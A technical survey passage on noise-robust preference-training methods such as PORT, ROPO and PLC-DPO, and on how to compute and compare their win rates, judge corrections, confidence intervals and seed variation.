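A wrong answer can contain correct parts. PORT, by Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, therefore assigns weights to individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. The DPO margin is a sum of contributions from every token position, and PORT multiplies the contribution at each position by:

γ × exp(−ρ × (F_loser − F_winner))

F_winner and F_loser are the percentile ranks of the two tokens' probabilities among all tokens in the batch. A position gets less weight if the rejected answer's token there is very predictable and the preferred answer's token is surprising. In the Everest pair, both answers start with "At", so that position would have a neutral weight, while positions where the answers differ could have higher or lower weights.

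This design compares tokens by position. After the first few words, tokens at the same position in the two answers usually have no particular connection, so a difference in predictability may reflect only word order.

The weights are also fairly even, ranging from 1.11 to 2.02 at most, because Zhu and colleagues use ρ = 0.3 and γ = 1.5. A position with equally ranked tokens has a weight of 1.5. If every position had that weight, PORT would be identical to DPO with β increased by half. Unless experimenters also tune β for DPO, comparing the two methods therefore tests the effect of a larger effective β as well as the token weighting.

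The theory behind PORT allows the flip probability to differ from pair to pair. Under this theory, a token should get a low weight where a flip is likely and where the token would change the model a lot. Neither quantity is practical to compute, so PORT uses the percentile gap instead. Across 8,752 tokens, the gap had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it is meant to replace, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

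Zhu and colleagues prove that a small amount of their ideal reweighting reduces the distortion from noise under a condition that depends on the type of noise. For Boltzmann flips, the labels must be noisier than the model's own preference probabilities imply. For random flips, the flip rate must exceed the average of σ(−margin) on correctly labelled pairs. That average starts at 50%, so early in training the condition fails for any flip rate below 50%, and reweighting removes more useful signal than noise. With 20% flips, the condition holds only after the average falls below 20%.

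The proof also assumes that swapping the winner and loser leaves each token's weight unchanged. In the practical formula, a swap changes the sign of the gap, which changes the weight. The guarantee supports the general idea of reducing the weight of risky tokens but doesn't directly cover the method as implemented.

### When a model confirms its own mistakes

Dr. DPO, ROPO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO use the model's margin as evidence about the label, and PORT uses the model's token probabilities. A margin of −3 could mean either that the label is wrong or that the label is right and the model has learned something false.

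Every margin starts at 0, so the evidence against a label comes from what the model has learned from other pairs. If the preferred answers in many of those pairs are confident generalizations, the model may favour "At 100 °C, as it does everywhere" over the correct Everest answer, even though the Everest pair is labelled correctly. ROPO then reduces the pair's weight and may remove it, while PLC-DPO may train on the reversed label. The pair that could have corrected the mistake now has less influence, so the mistake persists and can spread to similar pairs.

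Systematic errors make this more likely. Suppose labellers favour long answers so strongly that 70% of the labels in one group of pairs are wrong, while the flip rate for the whole data set is 20%. With unlimited data, DPO would learn a preference of 0.70 for the wrong answers. RE-PO with a reliability of 80% would raise it to 0.83, and the ROPO loss with α = 14 would raise it to 0.95, even before any filtering. rDPO would also reach 0.83, although it doesn't use the margin as evidence, because it assumes the same flip rate for every group and so treats the wrong majority as a true preference weakened by noise.

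Memorization causes the opposite mistake. Once a model has memorized a flipped label, the margin on that pair is positive and the label looks correct. Methods that estimate label quality have to do so after the model has learned general patterns but before it has memorized individual errors. The right moment depends on the model, the data and the learning rate.

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO for self-confirmation by flipping 20% of the labels. The flip state's weight averaged 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unflipped pair about 73% of the time. Extending the initial period of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training barely changed this figure. On 8,000 held-out pairs without added flips, the flip weight also predicted where an independent reward model disagreed with the label.

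These results show that the margin contains useful information about wrong labels. They are less informative about errors that the model shares with its labellers, because the experimenters chose the label flips themselves and the independent reward model may have some of the same biases. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the trained model and the reference model share systematic errors.

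Breaking the loop requires outside evidence, such as a few trusted labels or a separate reward model. Liang and colleagues avoid a reward model because of its cost and because it may be wrong in specialized subjects. Using a reward model also replaces the errors of the model being trained with those of the reward model, which helps only if the two make different mistakes.

### Matching methods to errors

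None of these methods reliably corrects a group of pairs in which most labels share the same error, or turns a poor winning answer into a good one. Their differences matter mainly when some labels are randomly flipped, the two answers are close in quality, or some labellers are better than others.

| Method | Errors it suits best | Flip rate needed in advance? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Honest disagreement that follows the Bradley-Terry model | No | Memorizes wrong labels |
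| cDPO | Random flips at one rate, with few labels per pair | **Yes** | Weakens true preferences further |
| rDPO | Random flips at one rate, with plenty of data | **Yes** | Overcorrects if the assumed rate is too high |
| IPO | Isolated wrong labels that DPO would memorize | No | Reacts very strongly to contradicted labels |
| Dr. DPO | Flips that produce a high loss | No, but β′ needs tuning | Neglects difficult pairs with correct labels |
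| ROPO | Random flips below 50% | Not for the loss; the filter needs a removal share | Turns narrow majorities into near-certainty |
| RE-PO | Labellers with different but constant error rates | No, it estimates the rate | Treats minority views as errors |
| PLC-DPO | A mixture of flips and ties | No | Reverses correct labels with below-average margins |
| PORT | Flips that vary between pairs, and answers that are only partly wrong | No | Compares unrelated tokens |

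## Computing win rates and other scores

Two experimenters who train the same model on the same data can report very different win rates, because the score also depends on how the models generate their test answers, how the judge compares those answers, which opponent the experimenters choose, and how they count ties.

### From two answers to a verdict

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. The decoding settings control that choice. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, while top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several improvements to DPO, used a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.1 and a limit of 4,096 new tokens. With a top-p of 0.1, the model always picks the most likely token if its probability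 is at least 10%, so its answers hardly vary. A higher temperature or top-p gives more varied answers, some of them worse, so every method in a comparison needs the same settings.

The judge then receives the prompt, the two answers and some instructions. Liang and colleagues told GPT-4 to choose the better of two summaries of a forum post, judging as most people would. Their prompt had no option for a tie. In AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, the judge instead gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). A model that gets a probability of 0.55 on every prompt has a win rate of 55%, but its win rate would be 100% if the same judge had to name a winner each time.

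Judges can also favour an answer because of its position. AlpacaEval randomizes the order of the answers so that any advantage goes to both models about equally often. Experimenters can also show the judge each pair twice, once in each order. This doubles the number of judgments but shows which verdicts depend on the order.

Suppose a judge compares answers from models A and B on 100 prompts, once in each order. It picks A both times on 40 prompts, B both times on another 40, and whichever answer comes first on the remaining 20. A would win 60 times if the experimenter ran only the round with A first, and 40 times with only the other round. With both rounds, the experimenter can count the 20 prompts with contradictory verdicts as ties.

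Published results show some inconsistency in judging. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare every pair of their models in two independent rounds. If the judge were perfectly consistent, A's win rate over B and B's win rate over A would add up to 100%, but the reported rates did not.

### Counting ties

With 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses, three common rules give model A three different scores:

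Strict win rate = wins / comparisons = 40%

Half-credit win rate = (wins + ties/2) / comparisons = 50%

Win-tie rate = (wins + ties) / comparisons = 60%

A and B did equally well, but only the half-credit rule gives equal models a score of 50%. Under the other two rules, the break-even point depends on the number of ties, so a model with a strict win rate of 45% can still win more often than it loses, and one with a win-tie rate of 55% can lose more often than it wins. Liang and colleagues use the half-credit rule, while PrefCleanBench uses the win-tie rate.

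Leaving out the ties also gives 50% here, but it can exaggerate a small difference. A model with 3 wins, 96 ties and 1 loss would score 75%, compared with 51% under the half-credit rule.

The choice of rule can also change which method ranks first. Suppose a third model, C, is also compared with B and has 45 wins, 55 losses and no ties. C ranks above A on strict win rate (45% to 40%) but below A on half-credit win rate (45% to 50%) and win-tie rate (45% to 60%).

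### The choice of opponent

To isolate the effect of preference training, *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) compares its models with an SFT model trained on the same data set. Other researchers use stronger or more widely available models for comparison, which changes what the score means.

| Opponent | Used by | What a half-credit score above 50% means |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Gao and colleagues; Imai and colleagues | Preference training improved the model |
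| DPO model trained on clean data | Cho and colleagues | The model is better than one from ordinary DPO without added noise |
| Chosen answer in the test set | Liang and colleagues, for summaries | The model writes better answers than the ones labellers preferred |
| Fixed outside model | Liang and colleagues, for dialogue; Viano and colleagues | The model is better than that particular outside model |

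Each of these opponents has drawbacks. A small model that beats its own weak SFT version 70% of the time may still be worse than a large model that beats a strong SFT version 60% of the time. Chosen answers vary in quality between data sets, and in mixed-quality data they may be easy to beat. A fixed outside model makes it easier to compare papers, but only if they also use the same prompts and judge.

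Converting a win rate from one opponent to another requires strong assumptions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of winning add across comparisons. If a model beats the SFT model 80% of the time, and the SFT model beats a DPO model 20% of the time, the first model and the DPO model should be evenly matched. This works only if a single hidden score describes each model's quality on all prompts. Suppose the judge ranks three models A, B, C on the first prompt, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Then A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, which no set of scores can reproduce.

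Dubois and colleagues can predict the win rate between any two models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, because all the models answered the same prompts and were compared with the same baseline by the same judge. Separate papers on noisy preferences rarely use the same prompts, baseline and judge.

Sometimes the opponent is unclear. In the heading of their main results, Liang and colleagues name the chosen answers as the opponent for all three data sets. But in their description of the method, they say that this applies only to the summaries, and that the dialogue models were compared with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Viano and colleagues list win rates for Zephyr-7B "against" its SFT version, but the same list includes that SFT version, with a win rate of 15.1%. Against itself it should score about 50%, so the opponent was probably GPT-4, as in their main experiments.

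#### Weak opponents

A weak opponent leaves little room for differences between good methods. Suppose a better training method raises a model's reward by 0.5 on every prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gain in win rate depends on the starting point:

| Win rate before | Win rate after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 points |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 points |
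| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 points |

Random variation also shrinks near the ends of the scale, but not enough to compensate. Detecting the improvement from 90% takes more than three times as many prompts as detecting the one from 50%. Very strong opponents cause the same problem at the bottom of the scale.

Viano and colleagues encountered this problem with SmolLM2, a family of small models. Their method Rating DPO, which is unrelated to rDPO, had win rates above 90% at all three model sizes, yet it ranked only third at the smallest size when the methods were compared directly. Direct comparisons avoid the ceiling because the two methods are usually close in quality, but the number of pairings grows quickly with the number of methods.

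### Length, style and other judge biases

Dubois and colleagues measured how much a model can raise its win rate just by writing more. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible, and compared both sets of answers with its standard ones. The win rate was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones.

AlpacaEval 2 therefore includes a length-controlled win rate. It comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

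log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term captures how good the tested model is in general, and the instruction term captures how its performance varies with prompt difficulty. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for this model. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. To get the length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero, calculates the probability of a win on each prompt, and averages the results.

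For example, suppose the model and instruction terms are both zero, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than its opponent's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, which raises the model's chance of winning from 50% to 65%.

This correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. On the leaderboard, a Mistral model trained with DPO had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for a June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were more than twice as long on average. After the correction, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

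Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it may be due to chance.

#### What length control misses

The regression can't reliably separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of the useful information it contains. Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the opponent's and about equally long. A simple version of the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. AlpacaEval limits the estimated length effect by penalizing large values of φ, which lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

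The method also needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model always writes more than its opponent, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how it would do at equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests that one of the paper's own length-controlled results may be inaccurate as a result.

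Controlling for length doesn't remove a judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists or for its own style. Dubois and colleagues repeated part of the leaderboard with three judges. All three ranked the five models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus even rated GPT-4 Turbo above itself, but the scores varied between judges. Mistral Large scored 28.2% with Claude as the judge, 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo and 45.5% when it judged itself. Mistral Large gave higher scores than GPT-4 Turbo did to every model compared against GPT-4 Turbo, but the increase was largest for its own score.

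### Correcting for judge error

Even random mistakes by the judge distort a win rate, pulling it towards 50%. Suppose people prefer A's answer on 60% of the prompts, and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time, whichever model they prefer. The judge then gives A a win rate of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. Random flips in training labels have the same effect on the preferences in the training data.

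If a judge's errors favor one of two equally good models, that model can appear better. For example, if model A writes longer answers, the judge might recognize 90% of its true wins but only 60% of its true losses, counting the other 40% as wins. When people prefer A half the time, the judge still gives it a win rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the general relationship as follows, in slightly different notation:

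judge's win rate = π × s₁ + (1 − π) × (1 − s₀)

Here π is the win rate according to people, s₁ is the share of true wins that the judge recognizes, and s₀ is the share of true losses that it recognizes. Solving for π gives a correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends and that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect diagnostic tests:

π = (judge's win rate + s₀ − 1) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

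In the example, (0.65 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) gives the true 50%. The experimenter has to estimate s₁ and s₀ by comparing the judge with people on a sample of prompts. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When J is small, dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the estimates. Fiedler cites a 2025 benchmark in which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%, so small values of J are common.

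This correction can be too imprecise to use in practice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared judges with human verdicts and found that GPT-4o-mini consistently overestimated the win rate of Claude 4 Opus. After correction, the confidence intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another method, PPI, starts from the human verdicts on the sample and uses the judge only to adjust for differences between the sample and the other prompts. Its intervals were narrower, at 0.35 to 0.44, but still too wide to separate two training methods that differ by five points.

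Comparing two models is also difficult because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Suppose the experimenter measures s₁ and s₀ on A's long answers and reuses them for model D. For D, the judge correctly recognizes 80% of wins and 80% of losses. If D's true win rate is 50%, the judge's estimate is also 50%, but the correction with A's values lowers it to (0.5 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5, or 20%.

Fiedler found errors of this kind in real data, although the judges decided whether answers to exam questions were correct rather than which answer was better. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, the values were 0.64 and 0.67. In the biology test, using the same error rates to correct both models' scores led to the wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate, with high confidence.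 In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave results further from the truth than the raw scores.

Anyone who wants to correct the judge scores in a comparison of training methods needs human verdicts on answers from each trained model. Fiedler notes that researchers routinely report judge scores without correcting them.

### Scores that need no opponent

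A gold reward model can rate each answer separately, which removes the need to choose an opponent or decide how to count ties. But the average reward can fall even when the win rate is high. If a new method improves 90 of 100 answers by 0.1 points and makes the other 10 worse by 3 points, its win rate is 90%, but its average reward falls by 0.21. Which score is more useful depends on how serious the problems in those ten answers are.

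Reward models can also be poor at recognizing particular qualities. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of reward models to see what information they contained. For a reward model based on Gemma-2B, the classifier identified correct answers with 74.5% accuracy but harmless ones with only 54.5%, little better than guessing. If such a model supplied the gold reward, a method that made answers more harmful might lose few points.

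Held-out preference accuracy is the share of test pairs that a model ranks in line with the label. It takes little compute and requires no new answers or judge. But it doesn't test what the model writes, and a model's accuracy and the quality of its answers can diverge, as they did for DPO in Xu and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment. Accuracy also doesn't show why a model ranked a pair correctly. Huo and colleagues give the example of a reward model that prefers a short, correct answer about mitochondria to a long, inaccurate one. The model may have responded to the mistake or only to the difference in length.

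Imai and colleagues also report a log-probability margin, the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. They chose it because it doesn't vary with the decoding settings or the judge. Unlike the margin in the DPO loss, it leaves out the reference model, so the two can rank the same pair differently. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −100 and the rejected answer −80, perhaps because the preferred answer is longer. After training, the values are −105 and −95. With β = 0.1, the DPO margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 15), or 1.0, so the pair counts as correctly ranked. The log-probability margin has improved from −20 to −10 but is still negative, so by that measure the model ranks the pair wrongly.

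Neither version shows that the model has become about 150 times less likely to write the preferred answer. The rejected answer's probability fell even further, so the model must now be writing other answers more often. Only a test of newly generated answers can show whether that is an improvement.

An average margin can also hide differences between groups of people. In PRISM, a preference data set that records labellers' backgrounds, Imai and colleagues found that education groups with few members tended to have below-average margins. These groups contributed few pairs, so their results barely affected the overall average. Average win rates, rewards and accuracies can hide such differences too.

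### When the labeller is also the judge

Gao and colleagues used one gold reward model as both labeller and judge, and Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 in both roles for their dialogue experiments. A model can then score well by learning the labeller's mistakes.

The argument for this design is that it isolates the effect of the added noise. When the labeller is also the judge, flipping 20% of the labels lowers the surplus of correct labels from 1 to 0.6. If a different judge independently disagrees with 25% of the original labels, those disagreements act like native noise, and the same flips lower the surplus from 0.5 to 0.3. This drop is half as large, so it is harder to detect. Using the same labeller and judge therefore gives a more sensitive test of how much the flips damage what the model learns from that labeller.

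The defence fails where the labeller is systematically wrong. If a gold reward model gives higher scores to long, false answers on some group of prompts, the benchmark may penalise a model that learned from flipped labels to answer correctly. It will also favour training methods that most closely reproduce the labeller's judgements, including its errors, so the ranking of methods can also be wrong.

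Using a judge from a different source than the training labels reduces this risk. Viano and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's scores, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the results. In Liang and colleagues' summarization experiments, people labelled the training pairs and GPT-4 judged the models. However, a different judge exposes only the errors that it doesn't share with the labeller. If both overrate long answers, the test will still reward length.

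## Combining results across seeds, noise levels and data sets

Repeating a noise benchmark from the start, with the same methods, data and judge, would give slightly different win rates. A reader who sees one method three points ahead needs to know whether it would still be ahead if the benchmark were run again.

### Five sources of chance

| Source | What varies | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
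| Flipped labels | Which pairs the experimenter corrupts | New draws of flips, each with new training |
| Training seed | Order of the pairs, starting values of any added weights | New training runs |
| Sampled answers | What the model writes for a given prompt | Several answers per prompt |
| Judge verdicts | Which of the same two answers the judge picks | Repeated verdicts, other judges and instructions |
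| Test prompts | Which prompts the test happens to contain | More prompts |

A new training run also produces new answers and new verdicts, so it averages over those too, but the test prompts stay the same. For an experiment with F draws of flips, S training seeds per draw, n prompts and K answers per prompt, the variance of the average win rate is roughly:

V(flips)/F + V(seed)/(F × S) + V(prompts)/n + V(answers)/(F × S × n × K)

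Each V is the variance from one source, and V(answers) includes random inconsistency in the verdicts. The formula ignores interactions, such as a draw of flips that harms only the medical prompts. The prompt term contains neither F nor S, so adding training runs does not reduce it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the prompts. One third of the variance then comes from the prompts and two thirds from the answers. With 80 prompts, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one) is 5.6 points for one run. If training added no variation of its own, three runs would lower the standard error to 4.2 points, ten runs to 3.5, and an unlimited number to 3.2. An experimenter who treated the verdicts from three runs as 240 independent ones would wrongly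 report 3.2 points instead of 4.2.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point with two models that never vary their answers. One gets 50 of 100 questions right and the other 52. Repeating the test gives the same scores, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Prompt variation can be ignored only if the prompts in the test are the only ones of interest.

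Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. In Miller's example with true/false questions, a temperature of zero removes the variation between answers to the same question but triples the variance from the questions, because the model is then always right or always wrong on each one.

The formula can also be used to decide how to allocate a fixed number of training runs. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 2 points across draws of flips and another 2 points across training seeds. Five seeds on one draw of flips give a standard error of 2.2 points from these two sources, while five runs that each use a new draw and a new seed give a standard error of 1.3 points.

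Repeated ratings from the same judge average out its inconsistency but not its bias. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that also account for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Adding test items made confidence intervals based on the ordinary standard errors less reliable, because the intervals narrowed while the judge's error stayed the same. This error cancels out of a comparison between two training methods if it shifts both methods' scores by the same amount.

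### Error bars for one win rate

At a win rate of 50% without ties, the standard error from the prompts alone is √(0.5 × 0.5/n), where n is the number of prompts. That is 1.8 points for the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval and 5.6 points for the 80 Vicuna prompts, so the 95% confidence intervals are about 50 ± 3.5% and 50 ± 11%. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports standard errors of 1 to 2 points for its DPO models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which fits this calculation.

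These intervals rely on a normal approximation that works badly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The approximation is worst near 0 and 100%, so a model that wins all 80 comparisons gets an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 80 wins out of 80, the Wilson interval runs from 95.4 to 100%. The smallest SFT model in the PLC-DPO tests scored 5%, or 4 wins out of 80, which gives a Wilson interval of 2.0 to 12.2%.

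Training seeds need a different calculation. Suppose three seeds give win rates of 54, 57 and 60%. The mean is 57%, the standard deviation is 3 points and the standard error is 3/√3, or 1.7 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the true spread, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 4.30 from the t distribution instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is 57 ± 7.5%, which includes 50%. The usual multiplier would have given ± 3.4 and made the model look clearly better than its opponent. With the same standard deviation, five seeds would give ± 3.7 and ten seeds ± 2.1.

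Without a label, "57 ± 3" is therefore ambiguous. In this example, the number after the ± would be 3 for the standard deviation, 1.7 for the standard error and 7.5 for half the width of the confidence interval.

The interval from the seeds covers variation in training, answers and verdicts, but not in the choice of prompts, because all three runs used the same ones. It also doesn't separate the variation due to training from the rest. In Miller's example, answer sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs on 100 prompts, so three models that score 54, 57 and 60% on such a test may be equally good.

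### Comparing methods on the same flips and prompts

Readers mostly want to know the difference between two methods' scores, which an experimenter can measure more precisely than either score by giving both methods the same random draw of label flips. Suppose the choice of draw shifts both methods' scores equally, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and other sources of variation add an independent standard deviation of 1 point to each score. If each method gets its own draw, the difference has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If they share a draw, the effect of the flips cancels and the standard deviation falls to 1.4. In practice the cancellation is partial, because methods react differently to the same flips. A single shared draw could also happen to favor one method, so it is better to use several.

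The same logic applies to training seeds when both methods use them for the same purpose, such as ordering the data. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods on mathematics problems with three paired seeds. For the smaller model, the methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points, but the gains within each seed were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

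For prompts, the experimenter compares the verdicts one by one. Suppose methods A and B each face the same opponent on the same 800 prompts:

| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | 360 | 100 |
| **A loses** | 72 | 268 |

A wins 57.5% of the time and B 54.0%. If the two scores came from separate sets of prompts, the difference of 3.5 points would have a standard error of 2.5, and the 95% interval would run from −1.4 to 8.4. But the methods had the same result on 628 prompts, and those prompts say nothing about which is better. The difference rests on the other 172, and the paired standard error is:

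√(100 + 72 − (100 − 72)²/800) / 800 = 1.6 points

The interval then runs from 0.3 to 6.7, which excludes zero. This takes no extra computing, only a record of the verdict on each prompt. If there are several seeds, the experimenter first averages each method's verdicts on a prompt across seeds and then compares the averages.

Wang found that when models are compared in this way, the variation between answers usually exceeds the variation between questions. For two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on programming tasks, the standard error from the questions was about a sixth of that from the answers. Two preference-training methods that start from the same SFT model are a similar case, so generating several answers per prompt can make their comparison much more precise.

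### How much do training seeds matter?

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other preference-training losses, with five seeds each, and tested the trained models on GSM8K. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ran DPO and a variant with three seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to reason in Greek, so their result only suggests what might happen in preference training.

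| Work | Training | Score | Seeds | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | DPO | GSM8K | 5 | 2.3 |
| Li | 19 other losses | GSM8K | 5 | 0.6–5.1 |
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO and a variant | Tests similar to the training data | 3 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Cho, Kim and Kim | SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 3 | 1.4 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised fine-tuning | Greek reasoning | 3 | 4.4 |

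These estimates of the standard deviation are uncertain. With three seeds, the 95% interval for the true value runs from half the observed value to more than six times it. In Li's data, the five DPO runs in the table had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while three runs in a separate experiment with the same model size and test had a standard deviation of 0.7.

Averages can also mislead if training occasionally fails. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, which looks more like one bad run than ordinary variation. They had already spent weeks trying to explain differences smaller than this gap and had built five more training sets to fix what they took for a data problem.

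Pooled scores hide some of the variation between runs. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports two KTO runs that scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall. They scored 35.0% and 41.5% on questions with four events, but tied on questions with six. Two SimPO runs had the same overall score, 57.2%, but differed by two points on the four-event questions.

Changing the seed can also have no effect. Li found that the data-shuffling software had ignored the seed, so DPO scored exactly 51.18% three times. After a fix, three new runs scored lower, at 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22%. Identical scores from different seeds are therefore a reason to check the code. Li's main experiment is also in some doubt, because 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical training losses across all five seeds.

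Once the standard deviation is known, a standard formula estimates the number of seeds each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the 5% level:

seeds per method = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / difference]²

With SimPO's standard deviation of 1.4, detecting a three-point difference takes about 4 seeds, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 31. The formula underestimates the number of seeds needed when that number is very small, because it uses the normal multiplier instead of the t distribution. It also assumes unpaired runs.

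Developers who want the best model can reasonably train several and keep the best. *Tulu 3* (2024) did this for its SFT models, keeping the best single run at each model size. In a comparison of methods, keeping only the best run creates the same bias as reporting the best of several removal ratios in PrefCleanBench. With SimPO's spread, the best of three equally good runs is about 1.2 points above the average.

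### GAPO against SimPO

Cho, Kim and Kim proposed GAPO (geometric anchor preference optimization) in the paper whose label-flipping experiments appear above. For each batch, GAPO nudges the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average difference in length-adjusted log-probability between winners and losers. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose difference shrinks most. Cho, Kim and Kim compared it with SimPO by training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback without added flips. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

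| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean ± standard deviation | Development seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO | 33.89 | 34.34 | 35.30 | 34.51 ± 0.72 | 35.70 |
| SimPO | 30.44 | 30.88 | 33.01 | 31.44 ± 1.37 | 32.10 |
| Difference | 3.45 | 3.46 | 2.29 | 3.07 ± 0.67 | 3.60 |

GAPO won with all three seeds, but that alone is weak evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win all three comparisons a quarter of the time. The size of the lead relative to the spread across seeds is more convincing. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero whether runs with the same seed are treated as pairs (1.4 to 4.7 points) or as independent (0.2 to 5.9 points).

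Cho, Kim and Kim left the development seed, which they used while designing the method, out of the average. They were right to exclude it, because GAPO scores higher with that seed than with any of the others. However, their main results table uses the development seed, so GAPO's score there is 1.2 points higher than the three-seed mean.

The results from three seeds show that GAPO's advantage over SimPO on these 805 prompts is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training. They don't show whether it would hold for other prompts, another judge, another training set or noisy labels. When Cho, Kim and Kim flipped 20% of the labels, GAPO scored 27.8% and Dr. DPO 27.4%, but they reported no variation across seeds. If the spread was similar to that in the clean runs, the 0.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

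### Summarising a noise curve

A benchmark with five noise levels gives each method five scores, and readers want one. The two methods in this invented example have win rates against the same SFT model:

| Flip rate or summary | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71 | 62 | A |
| 5% | 67 | 61 | A |
| 10% | 62 | 60 | A |
| 20% | 54 | 59 | B |
| 30% | 49 | 57 | B |
| Mean of the five levels | 60.6 | 59.8 | A |
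| Area under the curve, divided by its width | 58.8 | 59.5 | B |
| Slope per 10 points of noise | −7.5 | −1.6 | B |
| Worst level | 49 | 57 | B |
| Loss from clean to 30% | 22 | 5 | B |

The mean and the area under the curve give different results because the noise levels are unevenly spaced. The mean gives 60% of the weight to the three lowest levels only because the experimenter tested more levels there. The area gives equal weight to each part of the range from 0 to 30%. Neither is very useful to a developer who expects 20% noise, who would do better to compare the scores near 20%.

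A straight-line slope describes these curves tolerably, but it would poorly describe a curve that stayed flat and then dropped, like the one from Gao and colleagues, which dropped above 40% noise. The worst noise level is usually the highest one tested, so it depends on where the experimenter stopped.

Slope and loss also favor methods that learn little. The untrained SFT model would score 50% at every noise level, so its loss would be zero. Cho, Kim and Kim's experiment on Anthropic HH shows a milder case. As the share of randomly flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%, ranking accuracy fell by 6.3 points for DPO, 7.0 for GAPO and 7.4 for Dr. DPO, but DPO had the lowest accuracy of the three at every noise level. A loss is informative only alongside the clean score. It is also less precise than a single score because chance affects both of the scores being subtracted. If the clean score is high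 by chance, the method looks more fragile than it is.

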